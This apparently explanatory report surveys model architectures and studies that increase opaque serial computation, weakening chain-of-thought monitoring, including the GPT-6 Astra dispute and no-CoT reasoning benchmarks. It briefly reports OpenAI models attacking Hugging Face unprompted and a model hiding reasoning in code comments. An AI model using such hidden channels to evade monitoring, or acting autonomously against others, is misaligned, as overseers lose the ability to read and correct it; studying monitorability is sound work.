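Mamba is a newer kind of recurrent layer that avoids most of this growth. For each number in its state, the update has the form

new state = a × old state + b

where a and b depend on the current token but not on the old state. Two updates in a row, with a₁ and b₁ followed by a₂ and b₂, are equivalent to a single update with a = a₂a₁ and b = a₂b₁ + b₂. So the updates can be combined in pairs, like the cup shuffles described earlier, and 1,000 of them take only ten rounds. An ordinary recurrent network can't do this in general, because it applies a nonlinear function at every step and the combined function keeps getting more complicated.

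Software usually runs Mamba one token at a time to generate text. This doesn't affect Mamba's opaque serial depth, because a shallower circuit can do the same computation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore consider Mamba models only moderately deeper than comparable transformers.

DeltaNet layers work in a similar way but store a table of associations, part of which they can replace at each token. The multiplier a then becomes a matrix, so combining two updates means multiplying matrices, which requires a sum in every round. The depth per layer grows roughly as log T × log D, where D is the dimension of the hidden state. This is more than Mamba's depth but far less than that of an ordinary recurrent network on a long text. A variant of DeltaNet is responsible for Kimi-K3's unusual depth.

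### Sending hidden states back to the first layer

A latent chain of thought removes the limit more directly. Coconut, a design from Meta, feeds the model's last hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token. This is how the 80-layer model in the first section's example reached an opaque depth of 80,000.

A model with an abstract chain of thought still writes tokens, but uses additional ones with no assigned meaning in any human language. Under Redwood's definition, its depth grows just as fast as Coconut's, since nobody can rely on reading those tokens. However, each one carries very little information forward. Sheffield and colleagues think Coconut might offer useful gains in ability at a smaller scale of training than the abstract tokens would, which would make developers more likely to adopt Coconut.

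The full-bandwidth transformer uses both channels at once. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the last hidden state h with the embedding e of the token that the model has just written:

next input = (W₁h) × σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is elementwise. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each number gets through. The model still writes text that looks ordinary to a reader, and the extra computation at each token is less than 1% of a forward pass.

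Wang and colleagues state that this feedback adds no depth in the long run, because generating T tokens with L layers takes on the order of L × T steps either way. This is true of total depth, but the feedback makes it possible for all of that depth to be opaque. In an ordinary transformer, the path of L × T steps has to go through the written tokens, whereas in the new design it can also go through the hidden states.

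It is less clear how much serial reasoning such a model learns to do along this path. Training on one position at a time would be slow, so Wang and colleagues run the network over a whole text several times. In each new pass, every position receives the previous position's hidden state from the pass before. For most of training they use a single ordinary pass, and later they add batches with two passes and a few with three. Three passes carry a hidden state across only two tokens, so the model gets no direct training on long hidden chains. However, the feedback stayed stable for as many as 1,000 passes, and later training on long answers could teach the model to use the longer path.

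A model can also start training as an ordinary transformer and have feedback added late in the run. In one experiment, three quarters of the training batches were run without feedback. A developer who reports a low serial depth at the start of a training run would therefore have to update the figure if they later decided to add feedback.

In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), the network rescales the last hidden state, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds it to the next token's embedding. Training calculates gradients only in the last pass, so they never flow back through the hidden state into the pass that produced it. Models of up to 778 million parameters still predicted text better than ordinary models of the same size, provided they had enough data. A developer could therefore benefit from latent feedback while complying with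 one of the alternative rules in the last section, a ban on backpropagation through the points between forward passes. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes on the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward parts, which gives the next token more routes to the previous one's deeper results.

Developers can train a model to skip written steps and do them within a forward pass. This shortens the visible reasoning but does not increase the network's depth. The number of layers stays the same, so the model can only skip writing steps that fit within them.

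### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model produces many tokens at once, then revises them over several steps. In discrete versions such as LLaDA and Dream, each step takes in a sequence of tokens, some of them blank, and outputs a new sequence. Nothing else passes between steps, so Brown-Cohen et al. and Sheffield et al. count only the depth of a single step. The intermediate drafts may still be hard to follow, because the model can change the whole text in one step.

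Other diffusion language models carry something besides text from one step to the next. Plaid works on embeddings with random noise added to them, and Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma revises hidden states alongside the tokens. Their opaque depth is the depth of one step times the number of steps, regardless of the text's length. A model that produced 1,000 tokens in 50 steps would have 50 times the opaque depth of a single step. Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that they can often work out what DiffusionGemma's hidden states contain. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this work but doubt that it can replace readable reasoning, especially in larger models.

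### Weights, memories and other agents

The unread path can also run through the model's weights instead of its hidden states. With test-time training, a model updates its weights while it works on an answer. Each update uses the error at the output to change weights in the lower layers, and the model processes later tokens with the changed weights. Information from the top of the network thus returns to the bottom without passing through text.

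In the simplest form, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, and training never optimises the weight updates for their effect on later reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count these updates towards depth but accept that a reasonable definition might exempt them. They are more worried about meta-learned versions such as TTT-E2E, in which an outer round of training calculates gradients through many updates to make them more useful. This might teach the model to store its reasoning in its weights. The depth grows with the number of updates. If a model updated its weights once every 1,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer would involve about ten updates, far fewer than the number of times Coconut could feed back its hidden state.

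Ordinary training between answers still doesn't count, even though it also changes the weights.

Some assistants already save notes in text for use in later conversations. A future one might save hidden states instead. If it can read them, process them further and save the result, the serial computation can continue from one conversation to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore find no limit in terms of the number of layers, the length of the text or the size of the hidden states. Counting how often the system writes to its memory would give a limit, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues consider slow loops of this kind somewhat less worrying than Coconut's, and suggest that a more lenient definition could ignore loops that run only once a day or week.

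Agents that exchange hidden states create the same kind of chain. If 80-layer models pass their last hidden state from one to the next, 50 handovers make a path of about 4,000 layers. Agents that communicate in readable text do not add to one another's depth. Sheffield and colleagues expect that deeply recurrent models may take a lot of research to develop, but that connecting them through hidden states could then be very easy.

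### How the depths compare

In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the dimension of a hidden state. One transformer layer takes roughly c = log T + log D serial steps. The formulas leave out constant factors. The formulas for ordinary transformers, recurrent networks, latent chains of thought, discrete diffusion and opaque memory come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the others follow from the descriptions above.

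| Design | What can pass from step to step unread | Opaque depth of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Cached states, to higher layers only | L × c |
| Mamba layers | A running state in each layer | L × c, with a larger constant |
| DeltaNet layers | A running table in each layer | L × log T × log D |
| Looped transformer, k loops, separate caches | Hidden states, from each loop to the next | k × L × c |
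| Looped transformer, k loops, shared cache | Cached states, from late loops to early ones | Up to T × k × L × c |
| Recurrent network | A running state in each layer | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent or abstract chain of thought, T steps | The last hidden state, or invented tokens | T × L × c |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The last hidden state, alongside the token | T × L × c |
| Discrete text diffusion | Nothing besides tokens | L × c |
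| Latent text diffusion, s steps | Noisy embeddings or hidden states | s × L × c |
| Test-time training, u updates | Changes to the weights | u × L × c |
| Agents exchanging hidden states, m handovers | Hidden states | m × L × c |
| Opaque memory | Stored hidden states | No limit from L, T and D |

The most important difference is whether the depth grows with the length of the answer. Looping a model four times makes it four times as deep, while feeding its hidden states back for 10,000 tokens makes it 10,000 times as deep.

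### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026, most of this discussion concerned research models. On the night of 1 September, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, but also meant that it would reveal less of its "thinking". Reece's blog post *Astra* (2026), published the next day, identifies the technique as recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information's article compared OpenAI's approach to that of Geiping and colleagues and mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

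*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes the immediate reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Several other experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it much further.

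A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X. He blamed "confused reporting" and said the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Other OpenAI researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, made similar statements. Pachocki also said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

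His statement confirms a ratio of depths but doesn't mention loops. A model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would fit it equally well. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the use of looping, which would confirm the looping, but the passages he quotes from Pachocki don't include this. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still described the looping as something that "some reporting suggests".

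The essay's author guesses that there are three or four loops, assuming that OpenAI's recent reasoning models have somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. If Astra's stack were half as deep as GPT-4's, for example, four passes through it would give twice GPT-4's depth.

If Pachocki's figure covers all the computation between readable tokens, it rebuts the most serious accusation, because a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth does far less serial computation between those tokens than Coconut or a full-bandwidth transformer. The essay also argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and perhaps slightly easier, since reusing the same weights restricts what the network can compute. On this view, looping is a concern only because it adds depth.

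But the statement describes how OpenAI runs Astra now. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote Redwood's paper on opaque depth, pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set to a low number. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of extra training, and whether it would then perform better. He also asked whether the new architecture would make it natural to increase depth greatly in the next model. Such a dial is possible, since Huginn can run with anything from a few loops to 64. Other looped models do badly outside the range they trained on, so whether Astra could run at a much greater depth depends on how OpenAI trained it.

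The design of the cache could matter even more. "Depth of the computation graph" most naturally refers to a single forward pass. If early loops in Astra could read the results of late loops at previous tokens, the depth of its forward pass could be within a factor of two of GPT-4's while its opaque depth grew with every token. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache this way, and several OpenAI researchers who work on monitoring vouched for the architecture. OpenAI could settle the question by stating that no information goes from later loops to earlier ones except through tokens, which would reveal little else about the design.

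Pachocki also left out the counting method, which matters most if the two models use different kinds of attention.

In its safety report on Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI found that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models, mostly because the reasoning was shorter and less informative. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Better training could have the same effect, since a more capable model needs fewer written steps for the same problem.

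## Can models combine several facts without writing the steps?

The effects of depth and training are hard to separate in a model like Astra. Researchers have come closer to separating them on a simpler task, answering questions that combine several facts.

To answer "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model has to find the author, Mary Shelley, and then her birth year, 1797. Each lookup is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Mary Shelley is the bridge entity, which connects the hops but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Latent multi-hop reasoning means answering such a question without writing the bridge entity first.

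### Why each hop needs its own layers

The model can't look up the birth year until it has found Mary Shelley, so the lookups have to happen in sequence. Interpretability research suggests that a model stores a fact mostly in the feed-forward networks of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose an 80-layer model stores the author of *Frankenstein* around layer 20 and Mary Shelley's birth year around layer 50. By layer 50, the hidden state contains Mary Shelley, and the model can retrieve 1797. If the birth year is instead stored around layer 20 and the author around layer 50, the model finds Mary Shelley after the computation has passed the only layers that store her birth year. Writing "Mary Shelley" solves this, because the name then enters the first layer at the next position.

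*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if models stored facts in random layers, two facts would be in the right order half of the time. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in order one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. If a model kept two copies of each fact in random layers, it could answer five in six two-hop questions. Adding layers alone wouldn't help, because the order of the facts would still be random.

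### Early results and shortcuts

According to *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Sohee Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity, which links two facts, but often failed to use it to recall the second fact. The survey also covers *Hopping Too Late* (Eden Biran and colleagues, 2024), which found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it. Many failures occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late. Biran and colleagues could correct such errors by "back-patching", or copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and running the network onward from there. Back-patching gives the model both more layers and a second chance to use facts stored in the earlier layers, so its success doesn't show which of the two was missing.

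A model can answer a question correctly without combining the facts it depends on. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two steps are to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But a model could skip the year and answer "the United States" because it has read many texts that mention both Johansson and the country, or because it is a common answer. To prevent this, the researchers excluded questions whose starting entity (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

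Pan and colleagues report that accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when models could not use shortcuts that skip the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The models tended to represent the bridge entity internally when they reasoned through it, but not when they took a shortcut. A single model can use both methods. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues that found both real two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

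### Facts that no model had seen

Searching a whole training corpus for shortcuts is hard, so Balesni and colleagues used invented facts. They trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on separate statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, they also trained the models on two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn the task. They tested the models on two-hop questions about the remaining 243 sets.

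The models did well on these questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, even though they knew the separate facts.

To check whether the order of the facts was to blame, the researchers trained Llama's early layers on the marriages and its middle layers on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed at chance. (Bad ordering could not have been the only problem anyway, since it should have spoiled only about half of the questions.)

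The models did beat chance when one of the two facts was real. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to say who created that language. It answered an average of about 20% of the questions correctly across 17 sets of such facts, without writing anything first. No shortcut could have helped, because the person was invented for the experiment. The models also beat chance when two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

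### What upper layers learn from single facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts and on two-hop questions that used only 38,000 of them. The other 2,000 facts appeared only in isolation. After long training, the model could use an isolated fact for the first hop of a new question but never learned to use one for the second.

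When a model trains on a single fact, such as Mary Shelley's birth year, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on to the output. So the upper layers never learn to look up the birth year, which is what the *Frankenstein* question requires. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the hidden state after layer 5. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had more to compute.

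The same explanation would account for the results with Scala. A model has probably read many texts that use a real fact about Scala as the second step of an inference, but it has read none that use Hay's birthplace that way.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the network ran one block of four layers twice. Accuracy on questions with an isolated fact in the second hop rose from near chance to 97%, or to 84% when both facts were isolated. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

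Looping helped because it made every fact available in both passes and required the network to represent an entity in a similar way whether it had just read the name or worked it out. The hidden state for the bridge entity at layer 5 and the one that the entity's name produced at layer 1 had a cosine similarity of about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped network, where 1 means the same direction. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a mismatch like the one in the ordinary network, and it could explain why putting the facts in the right layers was not enough.

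The looped network was no deeper than the ordinary one, since running four layers twice gives a path of eight layers. This weakens the argument from the last section that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Sharing weights restricts what a network can compute, but it can also make the network better at combining facts without writing the steps, and measuring depth alone would not show this improvement.

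### More hops need a little more depth and much more data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how both requirements grow. They trained a small 12-layer transformer on facts about 500 fictional people, linked by 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table shows how many training questions were enough for at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

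| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many questions, the model reached only about 5% accuracy on three hops and 6% on four. The cause was the number of possible combinations, since 20 relations can form 400 chains of two but 160,000 chains of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. A curriculum of two-hop and then three-hop questions also reduced the number of four-hop questions the model needed from two million to 100,000.

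Depth was a much smaller obstacle. In a version with 250 people and ten relations, they gave shallower networks the amount of data that had been enough for 12 layers, and measured accuracy:

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Each additional hop took roughly one more layer. In a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, the people in the chain also appeared in order across the layers. Replacing the hidden state for the first person had the largest effect in layer 1, for the second person in layers 2 and 3, and for later people in higher layers.

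If large models were this efficient, 80 layers would be enough for dozens of hops. Large models may be less efficient, because these small networks had only a few thousand facts to store and no other tasks. Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops if attention does not depend on the starting person. But the bound they prove is L ≥ k/(8pdH), where L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. For their 12-layer model at 16 bits, this allows about 1.2 million hops per layer, so the theorem doesn't explain the table.

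Larger networks, with 24 and 36 layers, did not need less data. On the 250-person data, they still needed five times as many questions for three hops as for two, and 20 times as many for four.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that this ability depends even more strictly on training. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and facts such as a birthday. Small models recalled up to 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. Adding two-hop statements to pretraining raised accuracy to as much as 76% for people who appeared in such statements, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2% in all nine variants of the experiment. Statements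 that named the bridge entity (the friend or enemy linking the two facts) did not help on their own, so seeing the steps written out in training did not teach these models to answer without writing them.

### How much of this ordinary text teaches

Real training data are not designed to teach two-hop questions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text, then gave them what may be the simplest possible two-hop test. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, such as Ann. For three more people, it gives only sentences like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model is then asked when one of the people in this second group was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

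All the facts are in the prompt, so it doesn't matter where the model stores its knowledge. When a prompt without background text stated the birth year directly, every model answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. On the two-hop version, almost all models scored within five percentage points of guessing, except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. A model could get that score by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two, and most of the advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements.

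These transformers have 32 layers, far more than the three that Yao and colleagues' networks needed for two hops. In Allen-Zhu's other experiments, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop retrieval well from data designed to teach it. The paper therefore recommends that developers add multi-hop examples early in pretraining. Doing so could improve unwritten reasoning with no change to the architecture, which is a downside for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning.

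### Recent models on real facts

The largest commercial models have trained on far more text, and they do better. Ryan Greenblatt tested them for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, using questions that connect unrelated facts through numbers. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. Selenium has atomic number 34, the 34th state was Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera".

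Greenblatt took several precautions against false successes:

- The most common answer to each type of question is correct less than 5% of the time.
- The facts in a chain are unrelated enough that a text is unlikely to contain both the start and the answer.
- No hop relies on a stock phrase. "The 17th US president", for example, is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson.

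He also checked that the questions were fair. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

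The filler tokens were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. These models are at least a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

The Gemini results are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores. Progress between models is also uneven, as Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Scores also depended on which facts the questions used. When two-hop questions used better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

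### Answers that appear before the steps

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute, for longer chains, the usual account that a model finds the first bridge entity in lower layers, the next one higher up, and the answer last. They studied GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, using real-world questions with up to four hops. To see what a hidden state contained, they copied it into a different prompt and checked which entity the model then named.

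On two-hop questions, the entities became readable inside Llama 3 in the expected order. The bridge entity was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the question's subject, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-hop questions, the order at the end of the question was the reverse of what the usual account predicts. The answer was first readable at layer 4.2, the last bridge entity at 6.1, the middle one at 13.2 and the first one at 19.4. The answer was even readable at a slightly earlier layer than the first bridge entity was at the subject's position.

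Liu and colleagues conclude that lower layers recall many facts related to the words of the question, sometimes including the answer itself, and that attention in higher layers selects the relevant ones. They compare the early appearance of the answer to an intuition, and their interventions on hidden states suggest that the model uses it. The effect is stronger in weaker models and for longer chains.

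This result may reflect the questions more than how models reason. Liu and colleagues examined only questions that the model had answered correctly, which for Llama 3 meant 275 of 840 four-hop questions, and such a sample will include many that the model can guess. An early guess is consistent with the finding that models take the hops in order when they have no other way to get the answer, as in Yao and colleagues' invented data. But it means that we can't use the number of hops in a question to infer how many steps a model took. A model that answers a four-hop question in one pass may have needed only one or two steps in sequence.

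### Which failures would a larger model remove?

A shortage of layers can't explain most of the failures on two and three hops. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with the facts for each hop and repeated the tables and the question, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions, still without writing any steps. The model therefore has enough layers for at least some chains of four lookups. (Finding an entry in a table may take fewer layers than recalling a fact from the weights, so this doesn't prove that it has enough for four hops from memory.)

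The filler-token results suggest the same thing. Filler tokens add positions but no depth, yet they raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. The model therefore had enough layers to answer the questions it got right only with filler, and the facts were in a workable order. The extra positions may give it more chances to retrieve the right fact.

Models also seem to do worse when one step depends on the result of another. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death, with 89% accuracy. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it needs the sum before it can name the element.

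The collapse at four hops could be another sign of a depth limit. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at three hops was a bit over half of its accuracy at two, and a similar drop at four hops would have left it at about 19%, well above chance. However, Greenblatt's examples of four-hop questions all use an obscure fact as an intermediate step, such as an actor's day of birth or the number of counties in a state, and models have probably had little practice using such facts this way.

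A larger ordinary model has more layers for long chains. It also has more room for duplicate copies of facts, which would help when facts are stored in the wrong order. In experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Karmim and colleagues, size did not make up for missing training, though both groups tested only small models. Commercial models have grown in both size and training data, so we can't tell which mattered more in the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro.

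Developers could remove many of these failures by training on more two-hop and three-hop questions, without adding layers. Today's scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many hops a model of a given depth can learn to do. There must be some number of hops that an 80-layer model cannot do from memory however well it is trained, but nobody has measured it.

Trivia questions may also be harder than the reasoning that safety researchers worry about. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model looking for a flaw in its own training setup might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and their models did better when the facts were in the prompt. Greenblatt expects a model's best opportunities for sabotage to come when the information is not in the prompt, but he thinks the facts it would need are much more closely associated than Tesla's age and the periodic table.

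## How much can models work out without writing, and does depth predict it?

No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it has to answer without writing any reasoning first. The trivia questions in the last section test one form of it. Researchers also use mathematics problems, puzzles and chains of arithmetic, and often report the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in minutes of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time.

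### Making a model answer at once

In 2025, Anthropic let users write the beginning of its models' replies, so Greenblatt could start each reply with "Answer:", and the next thing the model wrote had to be the answer. He also put ten example problems with bare answers in the prompt. With OpenAI's models, testers have to rely on instructions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a prompt with instructions for Astra not to plan or check anything and to give the answer as its very first token. OpenAI's interface reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, and for Astra the number was essentially always zero.

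This check depends on OpenAI's count, because outsiders can't see the hidden reasoning. Subramani also got a count of zero for all 540 of Astra's responses to a set of trivia questions and puzzles, and points out that Astra got some of the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it had secretly reasoned at length. A model may also reason somewhere the count doesn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had its thinking mode switched off but could use Python, so it reasoned in long comments in its programs. A clean test therefore needs short answers and no tools.

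### From scores to minutes

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced time horizons to measure how well AI agents do long tasks. The tester needs an estimate of how long each task takes a person, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

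Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this method to easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school ones. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every nine months.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, to estimate how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Nobody timed people on these problems, though he thought the estimates seemed roughly reasonable. But a model might judge a problem to be quick for the same reasons that it can answer it immediately, which would make the curve look tidier than it would with measured times.

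Greenblatt avoided older public problem collections because Opus 4.5 had probably seen the answers. It answered 80–90% of those problems correctly without reasoning, no matter how difficult they were. On the problems he used instead, its success rate fell smoothly as the estimated time rose.

Astra's no-CoT time horizon is hard to estimate because the model does so well on existing benchmarks. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers put the horizon at 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The study therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Changing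 the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of their tasks gave estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The study's best estimate is 15–40 minutes.

The fitted curve is also very flat, with a k of about 0.55. By the formula, Astra would solve about 22% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon, but would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of a minute and a half or less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that such curves are sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make the curves too flat and the 50% horizon too long. On METR's own tasks, other reasonable modelling assumptions shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

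The average hides even larger differences between kinds of task:

| Task | Astra's horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting sabotage from another AI's actions | 2.6 hours | 1.7–4.8 hours |
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes | 17–41 minutes |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes | 1.3–1.7 minutes |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 17 seconds | 14–23 seconds |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to Sudoku | 15 seconds | 7–25 seconds |

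A person checking for sabotage has to read a record of actions line by line, while a transformer can read all the lines in parallel, so a task that takes a person a long time may not require many serial steps. Sudoku and KenKen are hard to split into parts that can be worked on in parallel, and Astra's horizon is much shorter on these puzzles. A no-CoT horizon measured in minutes is therefore a poor guide to how many serial steps a model can do, unless all the tasks are of the same kind.

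The comparison over time is more informative for mathematics alone. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, so Greenblatt's trend predicts a horizon of about 7 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at 24 minutes using the median over many resamples, or 15 using the curve that best fits all the data. AISI's tests, described in the first section, put it at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for earlier models. Human times from different sources may not be comparable, but on any of these figures Astra's horizon is at least twice as long as the trend predicted. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt asking whether Astra was an above-trend jump in what models can do within a single forward pass, and in mathematics it was.

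In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight of AI might erode. Its December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### What happens over a row of dots

Models often do better when meaningless text separates the question from the answer. On Greenblatt's mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it answered immediately after the question, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came in between. Dots, placeholder Latin and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well as numbers. Changing how the prompt described the numbers made hardly any difference, so the gain doesn't seem to come from encouragement. Among models that benefited from repeats, the gain was equivalent to about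 a 1.3-fold increase in the time horizon.

Astra gains more from counting. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, counting to 500 raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to almost 90%. On a set of numerical questions about scheming, however, counting to ten lowered its score by 14 percentage points.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute over the filler. In one task, the models had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The network's final step turns a hidden state into probabilities for tokens. The researchers applied this step to hidden states from earlier layers to see which numbers they contained. With ten dots after the question, the first number was clearest over the early dots and the second over later ones.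 The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

To test whether the model used these numbers, Brauer and colleagues used a simpler task with one fact, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. They took two questions that differed only in the fact and replaced the KV cache entries for the dots in one question with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from about the 96th most likely token to the 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both prompts, so the change must have come from what the model had stored at those positions.

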